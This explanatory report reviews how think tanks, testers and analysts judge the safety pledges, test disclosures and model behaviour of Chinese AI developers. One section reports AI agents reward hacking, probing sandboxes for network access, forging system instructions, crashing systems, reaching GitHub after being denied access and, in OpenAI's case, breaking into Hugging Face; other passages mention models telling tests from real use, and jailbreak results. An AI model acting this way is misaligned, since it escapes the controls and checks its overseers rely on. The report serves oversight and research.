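# How outside analysts have judged the safety and alignment aims of Chinese AI developers

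## What are outside analysts judging, and who are they?

Since 2024, most of the large Chinese AI companies have signed at least one public pledge on model safety. Think tanks, non-profit groups, government testers and a few commercial research firms have tried to judge whether the companies keep their promises, whether they publish enough for anyone to check, and whether the models behave as their makers describe. Their verdicts differ a good deal. Analysts often look at different things, and some interpret the same Chinese word differently.

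Nine companies matter most here. Alibaba, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok), Tencent and Baidu are large internet firms that also train AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms that specialise in them. DeepSeek, a start-up from Hangzhou, became famous in early 2025 when its R1 model set off a one-day loss for the chip maker Nvidia that was the biggest in US stock market history, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Z.ai has advanced quickly since then. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model of its kind when it came out in June 2026 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026).

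"Of its kind" means open-weight, a model whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it outside the developer's control. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. Open release is much of the reason foreigners care what safety work a Chinese company did beforehand, because the company cannot take the weights back.

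### The statements

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary promises in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promises to define thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework explaining how it will stay below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign that day. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached others, so he does not take their absence as proof of indifference. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and a smaller start-up, 01.AI, joined in February 2025.

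In December 2024, seventeen companies signed China's own pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) (the "AIIA commitments"). Signatories promise to set up a safety team, red-team models before release (have experts attack them to find faults), protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about a model's limits, and research frontier risks. They do not promise to hold back a dangerous model. Each company sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and should prioritize testing in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The text does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks carried out with a model's help.

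Singer suggests that the pledge lacked thresholds because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, and red lines could have looked like overregulation. He also points out that the alliance behind the voluntary pledge has ties to the government. It takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and the ministry's think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the pledge. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations that later fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company asked to sign the pledge in 2024 therefore had some reason to think that regulation might follow.

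CAICT presented a revised text in July 2025, which the security news site Secrss (2025) reprinted in both languages. The revision adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a passage on misuse in high-risk settings. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article on China's new AI safety association, describes the revision as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. That is right for misuse, but the revision puts less emphasis on loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The 2024 version committed signatories to assess "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and the 2025 version has no such phrase.

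| Developer | Best-known models | Signed the Seoul commitments | Among the first AIIA signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | Doubao | No | Yes, through its subsidiary Volcano Engine |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | No | Yes |
| Baidu | Ernie | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V and R series | No | Yes (the English list has "DeepQuest") |
| Moonshot | Kimi | No | No |
| Z.ai | GLM | May 2024 | Yes, as Zhipu |
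| MiniMax | M series | February 2025 | Yes, as Shanghai Xiyu |
| StepFun | Step | No | No |

Analysts also read the safety passages in technical reports, the papers that developers publish alongside new models. These passages follow no common format, and each company decides how much to include. Stock market filings have become another source. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* highlighted those of Z.ai and MiniMax as offering a new view of how the two companies talk about safety.

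The most demanding document is a company safety framework, a published policy that names the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. It is hard to establish whether any of the nine has one. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that scores AI companies, recorded in its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) that Z.ai had published a framework and was putting it into practice. That entry is open to some doubt, because FLI's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), from the same month, gives the titles of frameworks from five US companies and none from Z.ai. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the testing non-profit METR, includes twelve developers, none of them Chinese. The mismatch may arise because FLI takes some of its information from a survey that the companies fill in.

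### Anquan

The Chinese word in all these documents is *anquan* (安全), which can mean "safety" or "security". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, warns that it covers everything from extreme risks to a model's cybersecurity to the control of politically sensitive content. Some translators write "safety/security", as in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT itself translated 安全承诺 as "Safety Commitments" in the title of the 2024 pledge and as "Security and Safety Commitments" in the title of the 2025 one.

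Under the second AIIA commitment, a company promises *anquan* testing and red-teaming before it releases a model. Singer compares this with the Seoul promise to red-team for severe threats and sees "a surprising consensus" between Chinese and Western developers. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, wrote in 2025 that he associates the same promise with censorship. In the standards of China's internet regulator, red-teaming means asking a model a list of questions and checking that the answers are acceptable, including politically. Ten of the seventeen signatories helped draft those standards, so they knew this usage well.

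That is decent evidence about the vocabulary the companies use every day, but weaker evidence about what they meant by the pledge, since a company can help write a censorship standard and also worry about weapons. The passage about uncontrollable agents in the 2024 text is hard to read as a rule about political content. However, Singer takes the phrase "severe threats" from the Seoul document, and the Chinese commitment on testing has no similar wording.

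Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024, the Communist Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while concerns about generated content had a separate section. Sheehan concluded from this placement that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, though he could not tell which ones. The company pledges offer much less context.

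### What the law already requires

Some duties apply whatever a company has signed. Before launching a model in China, a company must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, and the model must pass the CAC's standards. According to Colville, the version in force since November 2025 requires developers to filter their training data, follow set methods for labelling data, and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes had already required safety/security evaluations, which Sheehan notes were also aimed at content. The 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit virtual partners for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out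 AI agent threats*. Nearly everything that concerns catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, remains voluntary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the first national AI security standards concentrated on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, and that lawmakers were in no hurry to pass a general AI law.

Companies take the binding rules seriously. According to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), ByteDance announced in July 2026 that it would take Doubao's agent features offline because of the rules on humanlike services, a week after Alibaba decided to do the same for Qwen. The government has preferred guidance to binding rules for frontier risks. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework has more on catastrophic risks than the first, according to a Carnegie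 Endowment (2025) commentary, which also observes that China is trying to make progress on these risks without heavy regulation. A third version followed in September 2026.

A Chinese developer can therefore make its chatbot discuss Taiwan exactly as the regulator wants, and comply fully with the law, without ever testing whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. When analysts accuse a company of compliance signalling, they mean that it makes safety statements mainly to please a regulator, a customer or a foreign audience, without changing its conduct to match. The accusation is meaningful only when a statement goes beyond what the law already requires of the company.

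### The assessors

Concordia AI knows the most about the companies and is also the closest to them. It is a social enterprise in Beijing that publishes a regular newsletter and an annual report on AI safety in China and runs a platform for testing models. In July 2025 it published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The framework is a procedure for monitoring and managing severe risks based on where a model is in use, where a threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible. The two organisations then tested Chinese and foreign models against it. Shanghai AI Lab is not one of the nine companies, none of which has to follow the framework.

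Concordia helps to write the standard, tests models against it and reports on how the industry is doing. It also depends on good relations in Beijing. When its founder, Brian Tse, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), he said he looked forward to working with developers and governments. Some of Concordia's headlines are still critical. Its *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced in May 2026 that safety against loss of control had stagnated, and in August that risk indices had risen severalfold. Its position seems a better reason to be cautious about its reading of developers' motives than about its test results.

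The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, has published much of the most widely read English-language analysis. It takes no institutional positions, so the views on China it publishes are those of Singer, Sheehan and their co-authors. They read documents closely and often ask where the United States and China might cooperate. Carnegie's president endorsed the Seoul commitments in the same press release as Tse.

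Other assessors start from suspicion. The China Media Project looks for party control over information and is skilled at detecting it. CNAS studies what Chinese AI means for US national security. It accepts outside donations and lists its donors on its website each year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), which gets much of its money from Australia's defence department, studies Chinese technology from a similar angle. CAISI is part of the US government, so it has an obvious stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, but it runs the models and publishes the results.

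FLI publishes a regular scorecard of AI companies, most recently the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades them against FLI's own firm views about what a responsible company does. FLI also campaigns, and in 2023 it organised the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies on how they manage risk. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and AI infrastructure, and Trivium sells research on Chinese policy. Because clients pay for their work, both have a reason to be accurate and quick, but also to keep the details behind a paywall.

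The field is smaller than the list of names suggests. Singer and Sheehan wrote *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) together. The AI Frontiers article comes largely from an earlier paper by the same authors, so the two are largely one piece of research. Singer and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia are both credited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and Gabriel Wagner's name is on most of the signed briefs Concordia published this year. Colville found that two scientists who contributed to the CAC's standards had co-written a paper with Singer and Sheehan. These ties are not improper in a small field where people need to read Chinese and understand AI. But when Carnegie and Concordia agree, they may have drawn on the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between analysts with no ties to each other.

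### Words, disclosures and behaviour

Outside analysts judge a developer's stated aims, its safety disclosures, and how its models behave when somebody else runs them. A stated aim is what a company says in public that it or its models will do. For example, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the 2024 Seoul press release that developing robust safety measures was imperative. On its own, his statement is evidence only that he was willing to make it. In the rest of this report, a safety disclosure means a published test result that a reader can match to a named model; a general assurance that the company tested its models does not count. CAISI ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and called its performance on safeguards and security mixed.

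A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can publish nothing and still train a model that refuses dangerous requests, or publish a long report on a model whose safeguards quickly fail. Tests of behaviour also differ in what they cover. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models answered with stock lines about government policy, while Alibaba's suggested some programmes and praised official ones. His small test provides evidence about political control, but not about whether any of the three would help with a cyberattack.

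Organisational news is easy to misclassify. For example, ByteDance had reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety by August 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). TechNode lists its work as data sourcing, synthetic data, data cleaning, standards and quality evaluation, although the department looks like the dedicated team that the AIIA commitments call for.

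## How much do Chinese developers disclose about safety testing?

Chinese developers disclose very little about safety testing, by either of the main counts. Concordia AI reviewed thirteen Chinese developers in 2025 and found concrete safety results from three. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases in 2026 and found results for 31. Neither organisation could see unpublished tests, so both counts measure how much an outsider can check. Because one figure is for developers and the other is for model releases, they are easy to misread as comparable.

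### Counting companies

Concordia AI published its first three comprehensive reviews of AI safety in China in October 2023, May 2024 and 2025. It released the latest edition, with an interactive companion website, in July 2026.

How much a company seems to disclose about safety depends on what a review covers. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covered risks from the most capable general models and from specialised models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. It left out most of what English speakers call AI security, such as protecting model weights from theft, but included the use of models for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical weapons. A company that published a lot about data protection and nothing about weapons would therefore have seemed to disclose almost nothing about safety. Some companies may well have been in that position, because Concordia found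 that several influential industry associations had set up AI *anquan* projects that concentrated on content and data security.

Concordia also listed ByteDance's Responsible AI team among eleven key Chinese research groups in frontier safety. The team had published on "unlearning" (removing something from a model after training), though Concordia noted that researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. Such a paper is good evidence that a company employs capable safety researchers, but it doesn't show how Doubao performed in a safety test before launch. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reported that Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 Chinese safety papers a month by mid-2026, but the same limitation applies to those papers.

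The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025. According to ZDNet Korea, Concordia examined thirteen leading developers and found that nine had published technical reports. Three of those nine gave concrete results from safety evaluations. None gave results on severe risks such as loss of control or help with chemical or biological weapons.

Three of the thirteen companies (23%) published a safety result, or a third of the nine that had written a technical report. The other six published none, even though they had already put considerable work into a report that was an obvious place for one. ZDNet Korea's account suggests that a single concrete result was enough to put a company among the three, so even they may have published very little.

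AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

### Counting releases

SemiAnalysis looked for safety disclosures for each of 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Nine of those releases (1.1% of all 857) had results available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. Reuters reported the figures on 9 October, in a story that The Indian Express carried. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) repeats the figures from Reuters, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

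The Arabic news site Arab 48 described the method in more detail in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis collected 741 models built for products and 116 research models. It recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (the short documents that accompany a release), release notes and technical reports for safety results.

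To count, a passage had to contain a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. This rule excludes general assurances like DeepSeek's. In a public document about how it trains its models, the company says it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Arab 48 points out that such a description differs from a test result for a particular release. DeepSeek does not say in the document which model it tested, what it asked, or how often the model failed.

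That rule excludes vague claims, but it counts one toxicity score for one model the same as a long study of whether a model could help make a pathogen. The count of 31 releases is therefore an upper limit on how many came with serious published testing in the documents that SemiAnalysis searched.

SemiAnalysis also would not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. This makes sense for tests of refusals, because developers often fine-tune or compress a smaller version separately, and it may fail against a jailbreak that the larger one resists. A later version may also have lost some of the earlier one's safeguards. The rule seems harsh for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a small model is usually less capable than the large model of the same family. If the large one cannot help with a cyberattack, the small one probably can't either, so a separate test would add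 little.

Counting releases instead of companies can change the percentage a lot. Suppose a company publishes a thorough safety study of its flagship and on the same day releases nine smaller versions without results. It would count as a company that discloses, but only one in ten of its releases would count as disclosed. The 857 releases average about 95 per company, or nearly three a week across the nine companies. Companies don't train new flagships nearly that often, so many of the releases must be such variants.

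| Unit | Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Concordia AI, to June 2025) | Published a technical report | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Developer | Published a concrete safety result | 3 of 13 | 23% |
| Developer | Published results on weapons misuse or loss of control | 0 of 13 | 0% |
| Release (SemiAnalysis, 2021 to September 2026) | Has a safety result matched to the model | 31 of 857 | 3.6% |
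| Release | Has one at or before launch | 9 of 857 | 1.1% |
| Release | Has no safety disclosure that SemiAnalysis could find | 813 of 857 | 94.9% |

About 23% of leading Chinese developers had published a concrete safety result by mid-2025, but safety results were published for only 3.6% of Chinese models. The 23% figure supports the claim that most leading companies had published no such result. It doesn't show how thorough the three companies that had published results were, or whether they did so more than once. The 3.6% figure means that someone who downloads a Chinese model will nearly always find no published safety results for that exact model. It doesn't mean that the companies ignored safety in 96% of their work.

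The 23% and 3.6% figures cover different periods and partly different companies, and the same three developers could account for all 31 releases, so the figures neither conflict nor show a decline in disclosure. The 3.6% also can't show whether disclosure is improving, because it is an average going back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when few people expected a safety report with a language model. A year-by-year breakdown of the flagship models alone would be far more useful.

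Thirteen releases are in neither group, since 31 and 813 add up to 844. Reuters does not explain them. They may be releases for which the company published something about safety that fell short of a result, or a result that SemiAnalysis could not match to one model, but that is a guess. Adding all thirteen to the 31 would raise the share only to 5.1%. Leaving out the research models instead would raise it to at most 4.2%, and only if all 31 were product models.

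SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' percentages to rank them on safety, because the companies name versions and sizes differently. A developer that lists every size separately will look worse than one that releases the same models under one name. The total for all nine companies is less affected, but those with the most releases still influence it most. Alibaba probably has a lot of influence on the total because its Qwen models come in many sizes.

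Two other limits matter more than this arithmetic. Eduardo Baptista, who reported the story for Reuters, stresses in his summary that the count covers public disclosure, not whether the companies tested internally. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figures for American developers. Reuters notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, which is decent evidence that they disclose more about their flagships. But American companies also release small models and minor updates, and the SemiAnalysis figures don't show whether their share, counted in the same way, would be 10% or 60%.

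The timing of the disclosures deserves more attention than it got. Of the 31 releases with results, 22 had them only after launch. Late results are still useful for a chatbot on a company's own servers, because the company can add a filter or withdraw the model. But a company can't withdraw copies of open weights that people have already downloaded, so a bad result three months later comes too late to prevent harm. For open-weight models, the 1.1% is the worrying figure, although it includes both open and closed releases.

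### The dangerous-capability tests

The most damaging finding in the SemiAnalysis report is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This result doesn't depend on how small variants or model names are counted, because one flagship model with a full set of tests would have been enough to meet the standard. It also fits with Concordia's finding from the previous year that none of thirteen developers had published results on weapons misuse or loss of control. However, a developer that published only cyber tests would still fail, so some developers may have made partial progress.

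DeepSeek released V3.2 with open weights in December 2025 and claimed that it came close to the best American systems. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim wrote that the model's documentation included nothing about pre-release safety evaluations. He acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and chosen not to share them, but considered it extremely irresponsible if the company had skipped them.

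Hashim wrote that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and that he knew of few concrete examples of anyone using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm. But he argued that at some point an open-weight model will be capable enough to help a novice build a weapon, and that the developer has to find this out before release because users can easily remove the safeguards afterwards. He cited Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its hosts eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

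He also worried that American companies would use the prospect of dangerous Chinese models as an excuse to cut corners. American officials, meanwhile, would have a stronger case for restricting China's access to chips if its developers couldn't be trusted to test. Both arguments apply even if developers only appear negligent, so a developer that tested its models without saying so would have needlessly damaged its own position.

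The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* criticised the same release more bluntly, stating that DeepSeek had done no documented safety testing before publishing the weights. No outsider knew whether it had done undocumented testing. The post also argued that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy and that Beijing already had the tools to make them do so. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also found no publicly available safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai in its December 2025 index, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. This is one more reason to doubt FLI's other entry, which credits Z.ai with a framework.

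Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to FLI's survey in the summer of 2026, and the American company xAI and the French company Mistral didn't either, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). FLI therefore had to rely on other material, but the lack of responses is weak evidence of anything else, because companies could have many reasons to ignore a questionnaire from a campaign group.

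DeepSeek has published some unflattering safety results, even if V3.2 might suggest otherwise. In *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, from the newsletter Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project pointed to a figure in DeepSeek's own technical papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate "risk control system" dealt with the problem. The China Media Project complained that the figure was buried, and it was unconvinced by the claim after trying to jailbreak the model on DeepSeek's website. Still, the figure is the kind of specific, comparative and embarrassing disclosure that critics ask for, and it gave the China Media Project a company result to compare with its own attempts.

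DeepSeek then went much further. On 26 November 2026, ten weeks after the SemiAnalysis cut-off, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation DeepSeek had commissioned. Concordia says it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It also says that DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings and could not veto them, and that the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results.

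These strong terms remove the most obvious way for a client to influence a report, which is to ask for changes before it comes out. The client still chooses which model to submit and whether to use Concordia again, and Concordia has an interest in more work of this kind. The number in the model's name also suggests that the version dates from 13 August. If so, the report came out more than three months later.

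Even so, an outside assessment that the developer paid for and could not edit is worth more than a dozen toxicity scores. The percentage of releases with disclosures would barely reflect that value. If V4 Pro 0813 was already among the 857 releases, one more disclosure would raise the share from 3.6% to 3.7%.

### What the companies admit about their agents

Companies learn things about their models by accident as well as through planned safety tests. Whether they disclose those discoveries became a pressing question in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Alex Colville, who has since moved from the China Media Project to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), asked whether a Chinese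 company would tell the public about a similar incident. He went through the technical papers Chinese developers had published in 2026 to see what they had already admitted.

Chinese developers have admitted quite a lot about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In a well-known 2016 example, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to earn points in a boat-racing game. It circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that developers can't eliminate this behaviour with patches, because it results from training a system hard towards an imperfect goal.

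An agent that writes code and uses the internet has many ways to cheat. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek each ran agents in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, and reported that the agents used whatever network access it allowed to look for answers elsewhere, including on the code-sharing site GitHub. DeepSeek disclosed the most, including that its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached GitHub by other channels after the company had denied it access.

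Colville found no admission that an agent had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident in anyone else's systems, and he knew of no outside evaluator with evidence of either. The papers describe agents exploiting gaps in loosely secured environments, which is considerably less serious than what OpenAI's agents did. The companies also wrote these accounts themselves and chose what to include.

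MiniMax chose to disclose the least. Its blog posts about its M2 and M3 models were candid about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and in training realistic chatbots, but didn't mention whether its agents tried to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot described its trouble controlling its agent but didn't mention any tendency to look for answers outside its sandbox. That omission looks worse after a test in August 2026. Frontier Security, an American start-up, ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a sandbox that accidentally allowed access to certain websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot may never have seen this behavior in its own training, but that is hard to believe given how quickly Frontier Security found it.

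Companies also publish safety tests of each other's models. In late September, Alibaba's AI group compared its latest model, Qwen3.8, with American competitors and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 tried to escape its sandbox to look for answers more readily than any other model. A company's finding that a competitor's model behaves worst deserves some suspicion, but Alibaba also disclosed that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. The researchers did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

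In these papers, DeepSeek reports the most misbehaviour by its agents and MiniMax the least. This shows only that DeepSeek disclosed more, not that its agents behave worse. Grading developers on the number of incidents they admit would encourage them to admit fewer.

There is also little sign that companies' disclosures match the commitments they have signed. MiniMax signed both the Seoul and AIIA commitments, yet Colville calls it the most opaque of the group. DeepSeek never signed at Seoul and, according to AI Frontiers, was conspicuously absent from the second round of the Chinese commitments in 2025. These two cases are only anecdotal, but they are some evidence against using signatures to predict openness.

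### Does the law keep willing companies quiet?

Colville thinks Chinese companies have an opacity problem, and that the government is a large part of it. His best example is Z.ai, which built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found and claimed to list only those that were already public. The ledger later disappeared from Z.ai's website, where the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Beijing has rules on how researchers and companies disclose such flaws. Colville concludes that even companies that want to disclose depend on channels the government controls.

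Z.ai seems more likely than most Chinese developers to want to be open. In August 2026, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited it with two of the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese model developer, both made within little more than a month, so a reversal at Z.ai is more worrying than silence from a company that never tried to be open.

The example is limited evidence about safety disclosure, because the ledger listed security holes in software, not results from tests of GLM-5.3. Any government might want some control over such a list, since attackers can read it too. Colville does not show that an official ordered the removal, and a company might move its findings to a state database out of caution or to please a regulator that had not asked. Still, the public lost a direct view of what one of China's strongest models could find.

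Colville's argument about incidents is stronger. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but do not require anyone to tell the public. He notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal requirement for public disclosure either. There, however, a victim may tell the public before the developer does, as Hugging Face did when it disclosed its break-in before OpenAI published its own account. In China, a victim would also report to the authorities, and Colville considers public disclosure by either the victim or the developer less reliable there. He adds that many of the companies have no whistleblower policy, which makes it harder for employees to report problems.

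His view has some historical support. He notes that public information about emergencies in China has declined under Xi Jinping. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, discussed how Beijing would respond to a major AI security incident. Its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information about what had happened. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued more broadly that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists.

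According to Asia Financial, the reviewers for FLI's December 2025 index commended China's reporting rules and found that binding requirements on incident reporting and content labelling gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Colville and the reviewers are describing the same incident-reporting rule. A company that must report serious incidents to the state is more accountable than one that need not report them to anybody, but only to the state, and foreign users of its open-weight models learn nothing from the reports.

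The legal argument is much weaker for test results. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules do not require frontier developers to carry out or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do, but the lack of a requirement is not a ban. Arab 48 reports that the latest AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's cybersecurity standards committee published on 14 September 2026, warns that models might deceive evaluators or conceal their capabilities. A company that published a test for deception would therefore be writing about a danger that an official body had already named. It would still have no duty to run or publish such a test, and it can satisfy official testers in other ways. For instance, ChinAI reports that CAICT invited companies in 2026 to register for its own safety assessments.

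Shanghai AI Lab is the clearest evidence that Chinese developers can publish safety test results. Alongside the framework it wrote with Concordia, it published results from frontier-risk evaluations, which AI Frontiers describes as building on the best international practice. Its state backing may give it political protection that a private company lacks. DeepSeek has no known state backing, yet it has published poor jailbreak results, described an agent that tried to forge system instructions, and commissioned an outside assessment that it could not edit.

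DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax operate under the same national rules but disclose very different amounts. Chinese law therefore can't explain why DeepSeek discusses sandbox escapes and MiniMax doesn't. MiniMax may be commercially cautious, have a smaller safety team, or have decided that nobody was going to ask. The law probably does matter when a serious incident harms people outside the company. No such incident at a Chinese developer is publicly known, but if the reporting rules work the way Colville fears, the public wouldn't know about one even if it had happened.

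## Do tests of the models bear out what the developers say?

Outsiders can learn some of what the companies don't disclose by running the models themselves. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and test whether it will help with a cyberattack, and the developer can't control what they ask or publish.

Outside tests can check some of the developers' claims but not others. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, according to Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). If a model then helps with an attack, an outsider can't tell whether it passed its developer's tests or failed them and was released anyway. Another of DeepSeek's claims is easier to check. Mint reports that the company says it uses safety data in training to strengthen the model itself. If that works, a downloaded copy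 should refuse dangerous requests even without DeepSeek's filters.

A poor result isn't proof of bad faith, because the score would look the same under several explanations. A company may want a safe model but lack the skill to build one, or it may have the skill but use it to make the model better at coding. It may also decide that refusals are wasted effort in a model that users can alter, and put its safeguards on its own website instead, where DeepSeek says its "risk control system" operates.

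Good test results can also be misleading. A model may fail to help an attacker only because it isn't capable enough yet, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### Concordia's risk index

Most outside tests are one-offs, but Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to follow models over time. It published the first results in November 2025. Concordia's summary of that release, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, covers models from 15 developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

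Concordia scores each model for capability and for safety. The capability tests measure skills that could be used to do harm, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities or troubleshooting a biological protocol. The safety tests measure, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the scores into a Risk Index, which is highest for models that are both capable and poorly safeguarded. A rise in the index can therefore mean that safeguards got worse, or that they stayed the same while the model became more capable.

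The summary defines the Risk Pareto Frontier, a measure related to the index, but doesn't give a formula for the index itself. A model is on this frontier if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In an invented example, model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, B scores 60 and 55, and C scores 90 and 85. B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. A is on it because the only more capable model, C, is also safer. The most capable model is always on the frontier, however safe it is, so C is on it too, despite having the highest safety score.

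Most of the models Concordia found there were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The definition partly explains this, because reasoning models are more capable. It is worrying, though, that they scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

Over the year before the first release, the record Risk Index rose by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. This record is a "cumulative maximum", the highest index that any model had reached so far, so it can't fall. One reckless release raises it permanently, even if every other developer improves, which makes it a poor guide to how Chinese companies are doing as a group.

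The trends for each model family are a better guide. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax's models showed early spikes in cyber, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines, while Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low in these three areas and in loss of control, where xAI's Grok, also American, rose sharply.

Concordia also found that open-weight and proprietary models were generally similar in capability and safety, with open models scoring notably lower only on biological risks. Since the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed, this suggests that the two countries' models are roughly equal across most of the field. But safety across the field was mediocre, and on one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the time. The Claude and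 GPT families were clearly ahead of the rest in a test of 31 jailbreak methods, where only they consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

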